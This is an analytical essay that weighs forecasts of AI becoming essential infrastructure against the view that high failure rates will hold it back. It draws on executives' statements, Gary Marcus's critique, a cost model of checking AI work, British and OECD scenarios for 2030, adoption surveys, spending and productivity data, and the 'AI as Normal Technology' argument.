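# Whether AI will become central to society or be held back by high failure rates

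## What the two sides predict, and how to compare them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human judgment, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or writing a program. Most of the recent argument is about generative AI, which produces new text, images or computer code, and especially about large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a passage plausibly. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in late 2022. These systems can do a great deal, but they also make mistakes, sometimes ones that a competent person never would.

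Many of the people who build and finance AI expect it to become basic infrastructure, like electricity and the internet. Their critics expect AI to keep making errors, and expect employers, hospitals and governments to keep it away from anything important as a result. The two camps often talk past each other, partly because AI could be used everywhere and still not be trusted to work on its own.

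### The forecast

The comparison with electricity is older than ChatGPT. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made it in a talk at Stanford on 25 January 2017, summarized in Synced's *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* (2017). He said electricity had transformed agriculture, transport, communication and manufacturing, and he saw a clear path for AI to do the same to many industries. insideHPC's *Andrew Ng on why Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* (2017) lists entertainment, retail and logistics as his main candidates. He did not say when this would happen. Stanford's *Andrew Ng* (2017) gives Siri, Netflix recommendations and bank fraud alerts as examples of AI at the time. "Transforming industries" is a loose enough test that recommendations and fraud detection might pass it without language models.

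Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further in March 2026, when he told an infrastructure conference that he foresaw intelligence as "a utility, like electricity or water", which people would buy from his company on a meter, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*. AI companies already sell their models' work this way, by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. But water is a utility more because losing it is an emergency than because it is metered, and Altman gave no date by which losing AI would be an emergency. By September he was telling ministers of the G20 group of large economies that using AI was "non-negotiable", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks*.

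Jensen Huang made the infrastructure claim most directly. He ran Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, until he resigned in November 2026, according to an NVIDIA press release. At Davos that January, he said that every country should treat AI like electricity or roads, as summarised in NVIDIA's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’* (2026). Two months later, in *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, Huang (2026) wrote: "Every company will use it. Every country will build it." He set no deadline here either, and even a company that used AI only to draft its newsletter would count as using it. Huang bases his confidence partly on a drop in errors. He argues that in the past year models became good enough to be useful at scale, as their reasoning improved, their hallucinations (fluent but false statements) became rarer, and applications built on them began to earn real money.

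Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the one who gives dates. He forecasts what AI will be able to do and how it will affect the economy, rather than its infrastructure. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power. If progress continues at its present exponential pace, which he grants is not certain, he thinks AI will surpass humans "at essentially everything" within a few years (quoted in Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In February 2026 he predicted that what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, meaning a large number of AI systems with Nobel-level ability across many fields, would arrive in one to two years, between early 2027 and early 2028.

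Amodei was much less sure when the revenue would come. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why Anthropic didn't spend more on computing if it believed his forecast. Fortune (2026) reported his answer that nobody knew how many years would pass between genius-level AI and trillions in revenue, and that even a slight miscalculation could sink the company. So the forecaster with the shortest timetable for capability was budgeting for the possibility that customers would take much longer. Even if Amodei is right that genius-level AI will arrive by 2028, AI could still be some way from supporting essential services.

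All three executives sell AI. This is a reason to look closely at the loose tests and missing dates in their forecasts, but it doesn't make the forecasts wrong.

### The counter-scenario

The opposing forecast, in its strong form, is that high failure rates will keep AI out of widespread production, meaning routine use on real work. This forecast is called the "counter-scenario" from here on. The British government's scenarios for 2030 include a similar future called "AI Disappoints". The best-known individual critic is the scientist and writer Gary Marcus, whose view is more qualified than its reputation suggests.

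In *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* (August 2023), Marcus argued that hallucination is a core problem for language models because they rely on autocompletion, which doesn't guarantee factual results. He saw no concrete reason to expect a fix soon. Making models larger had helped in some respects but not in others, and their behaviour changed from month to month, which made them poor components for bigger systems. He expected customers who needed correct answers to try the products and become discouraged, like the lawyer who relied on ChatGPT for legal research and had to promise a judge never to do so again unsupervised. If hallucinations persisted, he thought, generative AI would probably never earn a trillion dollars a year, and without that revenue it probably would not have the impact that governments were planning for.

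Marcus still expected programmers to happily keep using AI, because they are trained to spot and fix its frequent mistakes. He expected the same of marketers who need a lot of mediocre copy quickly. He predicted that AI use would shrink to work where someone can catch the errors or where the errors hardly matter.

He put no firm date on this, but he wrote of the grand expectations failing to come true "in the next decade", so 2033 is a fair year to judge him. In May 2025, The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) still described him as believing that generative AI is too flawed to be transformative. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, posted on 13 November, Marcus (2026) repeats the complaint about reliability and points to studies that find little return on companies' AI spending. He allows that the systems may be improving but argues that they may not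 improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. He also admits that the high valuations lasted much longer than he had expected, though he thought the end might be near. Anthropic went public the following week, in what The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* called a record-setting debut.

By 2026, much of Marcus's argument is about whether investors will get their money back, which is a reasonable question but a separate one from whether AI fails too often to be useful. A supplier can go bankrupt selling something its customers cannot do without, and Amodei's caution about spending rests on a similar idea. A crash or boom in AI shares is therefore weak evidence of how well AI works.

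Huang and Marcus both think that fewer errors lead to more paid use of AI. Huang thinks errors have already fallen far enough to make AI useful at scale, while Marcus doubts they will fall far enough, soon enough, to meet expectations.

### Three claims that often run together

People who doubt the forecast tend to switch between claiming that AI will stay unreliable, that hardly anyone uses it for serious work, and that people use it but supervise it. Each claim can be true without the other two.

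Marcus's programmers use AI heavily even though it is unreliable. Conversely, a system that works well may go unused because a regulator has not approved it, it does not fit a firm's other software, or the staff see no reason to change. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life after its invention, can lag behind capability by years. Much of the disagreement between *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027*, two much-discussed forecasts from 2025, is over how long that lag will be.

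Human supervision of AI causes the most confusion because both sides can cite it as evidence. Huang points to radiology, where AI now helps to read scans while demand for radiologists keeps growing. He counts this as a success because the software does a task and the doctor keeps the job. A sceptic could describe the same department as one that will not let AI work alone. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither settles whether AI is central to the hospital, since a hospital can depend on a system that it also supervises. Society depends on the electricity grid, for example, even though engineers monitor it around the clock.

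### The terms

Defining some terms makes the two sides easier to compare, and one small example can illustrate most of them. Suppose a company wants an AI system to read its suppliers' invoices and enter the amounts for payment.

Capability is what an AI system can do at least some of the time. If it has read a crumpled, handwritten invoice correctly once, it has that capability. Reliability is how consistently it does so over repeated attempts and under changed conditions, such as when it reads the same invoice a hundred times or a supplier changes the layout. Demonstrations are good evidence of capability but poor evidence of reliability, which is one reason two honest observers can form opposite opinions of the same product.

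The failure rate is the share of attempts at a stated kind of task that end in a wrong or harmful result. The kind of task has to be stated because a system might misread 1% of typed invoices and 30% of handwritten ones, and any single figure for how often AI fails would then depend mostly on the mix. For long jobs, it also matters whether errors at separate steps add up.

Production means routine use on real work with real consequences. A pilot is a limited trial before a decision on routine use. For example, a company is running a pilot if an AI enters its invoices while a clerk also enters them all. The company will learn the AI's failure rate, but not much about what happens when a busy clerk only glances over the AI's work.

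Checking means that a person or an automatic test finds out whether a result is right before it takes effect, so discovering a wrong payment in next year's audit doesn't count. Some work, such as a sudoku, is far easier to check than to do, but not all work is. To check the citations in a brief, a lawyer has to look up every case and confirm that it exists and held what the brief says it did.

Autonomy is how much a system may do before a person must approve or review its work. People grant it, so the same software can have a lot of autonomy in one firm and none in another. The question of how much to grant arises most sharply with AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as software or websites. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said in February 2026 that people would want to turn the work over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". When critics accused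 him in November of wanting to surrender human decisions altogether, he distinguished AI that governs, which he called a terrible idea, from AI that does a particular task with more automation, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints his post. Here, autonomy has the narrower meaning of autonomy over a task.

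AI is central to society if essential services would stop or badly degrade without it. This requires much more than wide use. Most homes in rich countries have a microwave oven and a refrigerator, and people use both every day. If every microwave stopped working tonight, cooking would take longer, but if all refrigeration stopped, shops would lose their fresh food within days, and pharmacies and hospitals would lose their vaccines and insulin. The number of users doesn't measure this dependence. Society can also depend on technology that few people use directly, such as the pumps that add chlorine to tap water.

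So figures on how many people or firms use AI cannot establish the forecast on their own. A better test is what would happen the week after someone switched the AI off, which depends on the alternative as much as on the AI. A company that uses AI to enter invoices will cope if the clerks who used to do it still work there, but it may not if they left five years ago, even though the software has not improved.

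### When a system that fails is still worth using

No single failure rate separates AI systems that everybody would use from those that nobody would use. A calculation illustrates why, using invented figures for one task, such as processing one invoice.

Let V be the value of a right result and L the loss from an error that nobody catches. The AI is right with probability p, and each run costs a. If the company uses the AI without checking, it gains V in a share p of cases, loses L in the rest, and always pays a:

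Unchecked use = pV − (1 − p)L − a

Now add a check, which costs k every time and catches a share d of the errors. Someone redoes each caught failure at a cost of r, so that the company still gets its right result, worth V − r. The errors that slip through cost L as before:

Checked use = pV + (1 − p)[d(V − r) − (1 − d)L] − a − k

The alternative is a person who costs h and, to keep things simple, never makes a mistake. The person is worth V − h.

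Suppose V = 100, L = 1,000, p = 0.9, a = 1, k = 10, d = 0.95, r = 40 and h = 40. The AI fails one time in ten, and an uncaught failure does ten times as much harm as a right result does good. Using the AI unchecked is worth 90 − 100 − 1 = −11, so the company would do better to leave the invoice alone. With checking, the right results bring in 90, the failures add 0.7 because the check rescues most of them, and running and checking the AI costs 11. That leaves 79.7, compared with 60 for having a person do the work.

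Keeping the failure rate at 10% and changing one other figure at a time gives quite different decisions:

| What changes | Unchecked AI | Checked AI | Person | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −11 | 79.7 | 60 | Checked AI |
| An uncaught error costs 20 | 87 | 84.6 | 60 | Unchecked AI |
| An uncaught error costs 10,000 | −911 | 34.7 | 60 | Person |
| A check costs 35 | −11 | 54.7 | 60 | Person |
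| A check catches half the errors | −11 | 32 | 60 | Person |

The failure rate alone therefore does not determine whether AI is deployed. Marcus's examples fit the table fairly well. Errors in marketing copy do little harm. Programmers can check the output easily and catch many of the errors. The lawyer's errors had serious consequences, and no one checked for them.

With the original figures, unchecked use beats the person only when p exceeds about 96.5%, and it beats checked use only when p exceeds about 99%. Checked use beats the person once p exceeds about 69%, so a system that got three invoices in ten wrong would still be worth using with checking. If the cost of checking, k, rises above about 29.7, the person beats checked use. For work that is expensive to verify, a cheaper way of checking may therefore increase deployment more than a better model would.

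It also matters whether people can predict which attempts will fail, because predictable failures are much less of an obstacle than the same number scattered at random. Suppose the AI fails on exactly the one in ten invoices that are handwritten, and anyone can recognize those at a glance. The company sends the handwritten ones to the person and lets the AI handle the others unchecked, for an average of 95.1, far better than 79.7.

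The model is crude, and some of its simplifications favour one side. It ignores human mistakes, which favours people over AI. A person who got 2% of the invoices wrong, with nobody checking, would be worth 38 instead of 60, and unchecked AI would then need to be right only about 94.5% of the time to match them. The model also treats the catch rate, d, as constant, which probably favours AI. Someone who has approved two hundred correct invoices in a row is likely to look less carefully at the next one, so the catch rate may fall as the AI improves.

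The calculation also assumes that whoever gains V bears L, but often a firm keeps the savings while a customer, patient or pedestrian is harmed by the error. If the firm bore only a tenth of the loss, it would count L as 100 and value unchecked use at 79, well above the value of having the person do the task. But the firm and everyone it affects would together lose 11 per task.

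## The British government's scenarios for 2030, and how 2026 compares

In 2023, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the British government's chief scientific adviser, described in detail what 2030 might look like if AI falls short of expectations. It rewrote that scenario in 2026. Enough has happened since the first version to check it against events, and the rewrite shows which parts of it officials had dropped.

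### How GO-Science built the first set

GO-Science developed the scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, and published them in April 2025. According to *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government. It started from 27 uncertain questions about AI and sorted them under five headings: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

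For each heading they wrote down two extreme but plausible outcomes by 2030. For capability, the low outcome was AI that improves gradually and only responds to requests, with a person overseeing it, and the high outcome was AI that acts without human input and improves itself. Two outcomes under each of five headings give 32 combinations. The staff compared every outcome with every other and removed the inconsistent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the final five.

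The experts chose the five scenarios to be varied and interesting, so a scenario's inclusion is not evidence that it was likely. GO-Science also wanted difficult cases for testing policy, so it left out any largely benign future and any new action by the British government. "AI Disappoints" is the only one of the five in which the main problem is that AI does too little.

GO-Science scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) under each heading. Three of the headings matter most for the question of reliance:

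| Scenario in the 2023 set | Capability | Safety | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 2 |

In 2023 GO-Science already allowed for very capable AI that people would not use much. Two of its scenarios share the lowest score for use, 2, and only one of them has weak AI. In the other, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", developers release highly capable models that anyone can download and alter, and accidents and misuse do serious harm. In "Knife's Edge", AI is equally capable but much safer, a few companies control it, and use reaches 5. GO-Science's definition of safety is broader than reliability. It covers bias and loss of control as well as how well a system works in new conditions.

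### AI Disappoints

In this scenario, GO-Science imagined that several high-profile AI systems would come out late in 2025 because their makers could not get them accurate enough. Investors would pull out quickly, causing a brief financial crisis. Many start-ups would fail, the big technology firms would gain market share, and the media would mock AI companies for overpromising.

After that, progress is slow. By 2030 the systems write better text than they did in 2023, but they still make mistakes where facts matter. They struggle with complex reasoning and other work that takes many steps, and they usually need close human supervision. Only organisations that have overcome the practical obstacles run semi-autonomous agents. Accuracy takes longer to fix than expected, partly because of a lack of good data, and investors move their money to fusion energy and quantum computing. Many AI researchers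 despair because they think they could fix the faults if someone funded the work.

In this scenario, therefore, AI's inaccuracy discourages the investment that might have made it more accurate. Many companies also hold their data in a form that AI cannot use well, and lack the skilled staff to fix it. Large companies, start-ups and highly skilled people use AI moderately, while smaller firms and the public sector use it little. Some companies keep quiet about the AI in their products in case it puts buyers off. Productivity improves only marginally, and most jobs stay as they were.

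No such crash came in 2025. According to GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. ChatGPT had roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 and around 800 million by late 2025. The forecast about reasoning has been no more accurate. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US central bank staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), gives the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem as an example of AI speeding up research. The problem concerns the equations for the motion of fluids, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a solution.

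### Slow Burn

In June 2026 GO-Science published a new set of scenarios, written with two other parts of the British government. GO-Science kept the method but moved the effect on jobs from "use" to a new sixth heading. The mildest new scenario is "Slow Burn".

In the Slow Burn scenario, AI keeps improving quickly until 2028. Then progress slows because computing power runs short, the current designs reach their limits and there is too little good data for specialised work. Share prices fall that year, credit tightens and many start-ups collapse, but Britain avoids a recession. By 2030 AI writes nearly all code, beats experts at software and cybersecurity, and does well-defined tasks about as well as a competent human assistant. It remains weaker than skilled people at open-ended work such as setting strategy or negotiating. It is more reliable than in 2026, but people still have to step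 in occasionally, and agents sometimes unexpectedly delete emails or documents.

People use this AI widely, but they give it little access to their systems and little autonomy. GO-Science gives four reasons: public acceptance, reliability, legal liability and how well organisations adapt. Populist parties campaign against AI, which discourages some organisations from using it, especially in health care, education and criminal justice. Office workers run several agents through the day and check on them periodically instead of handing the work over completely, and the economy gains very little.

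Unreliability is one of four things holding AI back, and fixing it would not remove the other three. Even if an AI made fewer mistakes than a person, a hospital would still be unsure who would pay for the ones it did make.

In an annex, GO-Science matches the new scenarios to the old ones. Slow Burn replaces AI Disappoints because AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint", even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive. Even without better models, firms could find new ways to build existing ones into their products. GO-Science raised the score for access because companies that focus on products would probably leave reasonably good open models available. The score rises from 1 to 2 in the annex, but it is 3 in the scenario itself. GO-Science also cut the score for adoption, previously called "use", from 2 to 1 because Slow Burn now represents the lowest adoption it thinks plausible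 by 2030.

That cut is misleading because the scale changed between the two sets. In 2023, the low end of use meant that businesses had developed few attractive AI products and that AI played a smaller part in daily life. In 2026, a 1 for adoption means that people and businesses use AI regularly, though mostly for certain tasks and in certain sectors, and with tight limits on its autonomy. The 1 for adoption in Slow Burn therefore means much more use of AI than the 2 for use in AI Disappoints did. A 1 for capability now means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026.

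By mid-2026, GO-Science no longer considered the strong counter-scenario, in which failures keep AI out of widespread production, plausible for 2030. This is the judgement of officials and the experts they consulted, and they declined to estimate how likely any scenario was. It is still a notable concession to the forecasters, because the exercise is meant to make ministers think about futures they would rather ignore.

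GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, reasoning that better reliability creates more uses and more trust. It concedes that law, culture and organisational habits could keep adoption low even if capability were high, but none of its five new scenarios shows this. The 2023 set had one that came close, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", but GO-Science merged it into "Take-Off", in which most businesses use AI. A sceptic in 2026 can hardly argue that AI is incapable, so the counter-scenario that most needs testing is one in which AI is very capable but few people trust it.

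The adoption scale also combines how widely AI is used with how much autonomy it has. Its top score describes AI that is present throughout the economy and acts with significant autonomy. A country whose hospitals depended on AI but whose doctors approved every decision would be hard to place on the scale.

Britain's AI Security Institute analysed more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to outside tools, and sorted them into five levels of autonomy. GO-Science reports that, among those built for finance between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing number let AI take consequential actions such as transferring assets or placing trades, while others only let it read and analyse data. This is some evidence against the Slow Burn scenario, but the analysis counted what developers offered, and firms may not have used all of it.

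### The OECD's plateau

In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published four scenarios of its own in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), ranging from stalled to accelerated progress. They focus more on what AI can do than on how people use it. In the most pessimistic, "Progress Stalls", AI stops improving soon after 2025, and the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. These systems know a great deal but still hallucinate and lose track of what they are doing on long tasks. They also need people to write detailed prompts, supply the context and review the results.

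Hobbs and colleagues give reasons to expect AI progress to slow and reasons to doubt that it will. Making models bigger may already be bringing smaller gains than developers expected. Training models to reason may not help much outside mathematics and coding, and the field has had "winters" before, when new ideas dried up. However, researchers have a long record of finding better algorithms, and larger models would probably still bring some improvement even if the gains were disappointing. The experts they consulted did not think the evidence ruled out any of the four scenarios.

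Part of the Progress Stalls scenario is already out of date. It has AI's progress in software work levelling off at tasks that take a person about four hours, double what AI could do when the paper was written. But in February 2026, the month the paper came out, the evaluation group METR, whose figures GO-Science cites, put the length at about 12 hours. AI did not stall in software in 2025, though it could still stall later or in other kinds of work.

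The paper compares AI to passenger aircraft, which got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots because flying faster was impractical. Airliners today are no faster, but they carry vastly more people, and whole economies depend on them. Hobbs and colleagues likewise expect AI to keep spreading in the Progress Stalls scenario, so a halt in capability gains would not be enough to produce the counter-scenario.

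They also report that hallucinations and a lack of robustness continued to reduce reliability substantially in 2025. In the AI Disappoints loop, such inaccuracy was supposed to frighten investors, but it did not.

### How many firms and workers use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI range from a quarter to more than two thirds, mostly because surveyors ask different people different questions.

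The newest official British figures come from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026), published on 29 October. ABC Money's *BCC says wider AI adoption could lift UK GDP more than 10%* (2026) reports the main results. In the United States, the Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of employers every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous fortnight. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the answers over time, and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) breaks them down by firm size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, also weights them by each firm's number of employees.

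The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) draws on a survey of American workers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reprints findings from a survey of small firms by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

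| Whose use of AI | Period | Share using it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| British firms | 2026 | 32% | ABC Money |
| US firms | to 1 November 2026 | 25% | Kent Applied |
| US firms with 250 or more staff | to October 2026 | 41% | Willison |
| US firms, weighted by number of staff | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US workers, generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% | Federal Reserve |
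| Firms in four countries, according to executives | published February 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| US small firms | 2026 | 66% | Texas Border Business |

Survey estimates of AI use can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services", and in September 2025 about 12% of the largest firms said yes. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and by February 2026 about 30% said yes, as Willison shows. Most of that increase probably came from the new wording. Since 19 October 2026 a presidential order has required the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI". This has made little visible difference so far, with 24.6% of firms answering yes just before the change and 25.0% a month later.

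Estimates of AI use also depend on the sample. The Chamber of Commerce found that 66% of small firms used AI, while the Census Bureau's figures for firms with fewer than 50 staff are between 21% and 24%. The Census Bureau's figures are safer to rely on because its sample is nationally representative and it has no stake in the answer.

Workers report more AI use than firms do. In the winter of 2025–26, the American firms that reported using AI employed 32% of the workforce covered by the Census Bureau's survey, and surely not all of those employees used it. Yet 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. Some of the difference may come from government workers, whom the Bureau's survey leaves out. The rest must be people using AI at firms whose managers did not know or did not say. If so, the official count understates use, and nobody at those firms is systematically checking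 the results.

AI use is rising, whatever its true level. ABC Money puts use among British firms at 16% in 2025, half the 2026 figure, and in June GO-Science was still using an estimate of about one firm in four. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 17% to 20% of American firms used AI between December and May, and 20% to 23% expected to use it six months later. By early October the figure was 24.6%, slightly more than the firms had predicted.

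GO-Science assumes that about half of businesses have adopted AI by 2030 in "Augmented Growth", a scenario of an economic boom with people still in charge of most tasks. Among large British firms the share is already 52%. Current adoption is evidence against AI Disappoints, in which most firms lose interest, but it does not distinguish between the 2026 scenarios. Adoption among all British firms could plausibly reach half before 2030 even if they use AI as cautiously as in Slow Burn.

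Dependence is harder to find in the data. The Census Bureau counts a firm as a user if it used AI for anything, even once, in two weeks. Two surveys come closer to measuring dependence. In the British survey, 14% of firms rated AI as highly or critically important to their work. In the Chamber of Commerce's, 78% of small firms using AI said that limited access to it would slow their growth, and 75% said it would hurt their profits. The Chamber's question encourages firms to say yes, and its members would like less regulation of AI. Even if firms answered truthfully, slower growth is much less serious than an essential service stopping.

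### What the spending measures

Spending on AI is easier to count. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Those four companies and Oracle have made more than $3 trillion of future commitments, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), though the count includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that Americans are spending roughly $840 billion a year, about 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. That share is already larger than the telecoms boom reached in the late 1990s.

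This spending reflects what investors expect. Some of it meets existing demand, and Carollo and colleagues note that the AI companies' revenue has grown extremely fast. But a data centre takes time to build and years to pay for itself, so its backers are counting on customers they do not yet have. They could be wrong, as the telecoms investors were. The loop in AI Disappoints has not occurred in 2025 or 2026, because developers have had ample money to work on reliability.

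Furman also simulated the effects on the American economy with the Federal Reserve's model. He found that the building boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, since most of the equipment is imported, and by about 0.6% when the accompanying rise in share prices is included. In the model, losing both would lower growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, "nothing resembling a recession". This is closer to the mild correction in Slow Burn than to the financial crisis in AI Disappoints. Furman warns against treating the results of one model as definitive.

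### Why productivity has barely moved

If AI were already doing a large share of the economy's work well, workers should be producing noticeably more per hour. US output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Furman thinks AI is beginning to raise productivity, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues find that the recent pickup in American productivity mostly predates generative AI. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on jobs or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Half of British adopters did report a productivity gain, generally a modest one.

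On this point AI Disappoints looks fairly accurate, but that doesn't show that AI fails too often to be useful, because people still use it so little that even excellent AI would barely affect the figures. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If 41% of workers did the same in a 40-hour week, and AI let them get 56% more done in that time, which is the largest gain GO-Science quotes from studies of particular tasks, total output would rise by 0.41 × (1.5 ÷ 40) × 0.56, or about 0.9%. Spread over three years, that is 0.3 percentage points a year, which would be very hard to detect in figures that already vary by more than that.

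The executives may use AI for only 1.5 hours because it is unreliable, but habit or a lack of training may also be the reason. Limited skills, expertise or knowledge affected 67% of British firms that had adopted AI and 78% of those planning to. Most firms have also had little time to reorganise their work around AI, and earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity. The national statistics cannot separate these causes, so we need evidence on particular kinds of work to find out how much failure rates matter.

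The optimists' numbers also depend on how much work people are willing to give to AI. ABC Money describes modelling for the British Chambers of Commerce, a business group, using two scenarios researched by Anthropic. In the moderate scenario, AI raises productivity by 35% on 4% of work tasks by 2030, and GDP in 2031 is around 2% higher than it would otherwise have been. In the high scenario, AI raises productivity by 57% on 12% of tasks, and GDP is more than 10% higher. The gain on each task is about 1.6 times as large in the high scenario, but the share of tasks is three times as large, which accounts for most of the difference in GDP.

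## The argument that AI will spread slowly, and the replies

The small productivity gains of 2026 are roughly what readers of *AI as Normal Technology* would have expected. In this essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy as electricity did, and that this will also take decades.

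Unlike sceptics such as Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, although their previous book, *AI Snake Oil*, dealt with dubious and harmful uses of AI. In September 2025 they posted a guide to the essay on their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, explaining that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep improving quickly. In their view, neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is therefore evidence for or against their forecast.

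### Why a better model does not quickly change a workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into a product. Diffusion spreads the product, which often means changing habits, organisations and laws. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A developer trains a better language model, someone uses it to build a better legal research tool, and someone then has to persuade large numbers of law firms to adopt it. Even if the first step took a week, the third could take decades.

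Innovation is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself, because losing did no harm. Developers of driverless cars also improved their software by letting it drive and learning from the results, but safety limited how many cars they could put on the road, and the process took over two decades. Booking travel is less dangerous than driving, but few travel companies would let an AI agent learn by ruining thousands of customers' holidays. Much of what an agent needs to know is also unwritten and differs between organisations, so it may have to be learned separately in each one.

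Forecasts based on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, tend to overstate how soon AI will change real work. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests recalling and applying legal knowledge, which language models do well, and largely ignores the rest of a lawyer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks in general have this bias. An examiner can easily grade an AI that sorts legal requests by area of law because each request has a right answer. Nobody can grade a court filing that way, though automating court filings would change the profession far more.

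They also argue that AI's reliability lags behind its capability, and that this gap has been a major barrier to building useful agents. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they and their colleague Stephan Rabanser proposed in February 2026 that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy.

Where errors do serious harm, organisations wait for proof that AI is safe before using it. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 applications in which software predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most still used decades-old statistical techniques, with a few hand-picked factors and a formula simple enough to inspect. A more complex model might predict better, but its developers would struggle to foresee how it could go wrong. For example, a sepsis warning tool looked accurate in testing but performed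 far worse in hospitals. Regulators reinforce this caution. Newer methods may still work in these jobs, but showing they are safe takes years.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and reversible actions to having a person approve every decision. They expect that such a reviewer would either approve everything without checking or slow the firm down until a less careful competitor beat it. They also expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI. They think firms will mostly control AI out of self-interest, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". That is true if the firm pays for the errors. In the invoice example, a firm that bore only a tenth of the loss would run the unreliable system unchecked. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this problem, and list steamboats, mining and meatpacking among the industries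 that competed by cutting safety until regulators made companies bear the cost. Their forecast of cautious adoption therefore depends on regulators doing the same for AI.

### How good the electricity analogy is

Much of the historical support for the claim that AI will take decades to spread comes from the economic historian Paul David. Narayanan and Kapoor cite his finding that electric dynamos (generators) were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882.

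A steam-powered factory typically had one engine turning a long shaft, which drove the machines through belts. Many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor, left everything else in place and gained little. The large gains came after they gave the machines their own motors, arranged them in the order of the work and rebuilt the factory around the production line. This required different buildings, management, hiring and training, and firms in each industry had to experiment to learn what worked.

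Adding AI to an old procedure may likewise save little. A law firm whose associates draft faster but whose partners still read every page at the old speed is in much the same position as the factory owner with one big motor. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation or other outside constraints hold back the slow parts.

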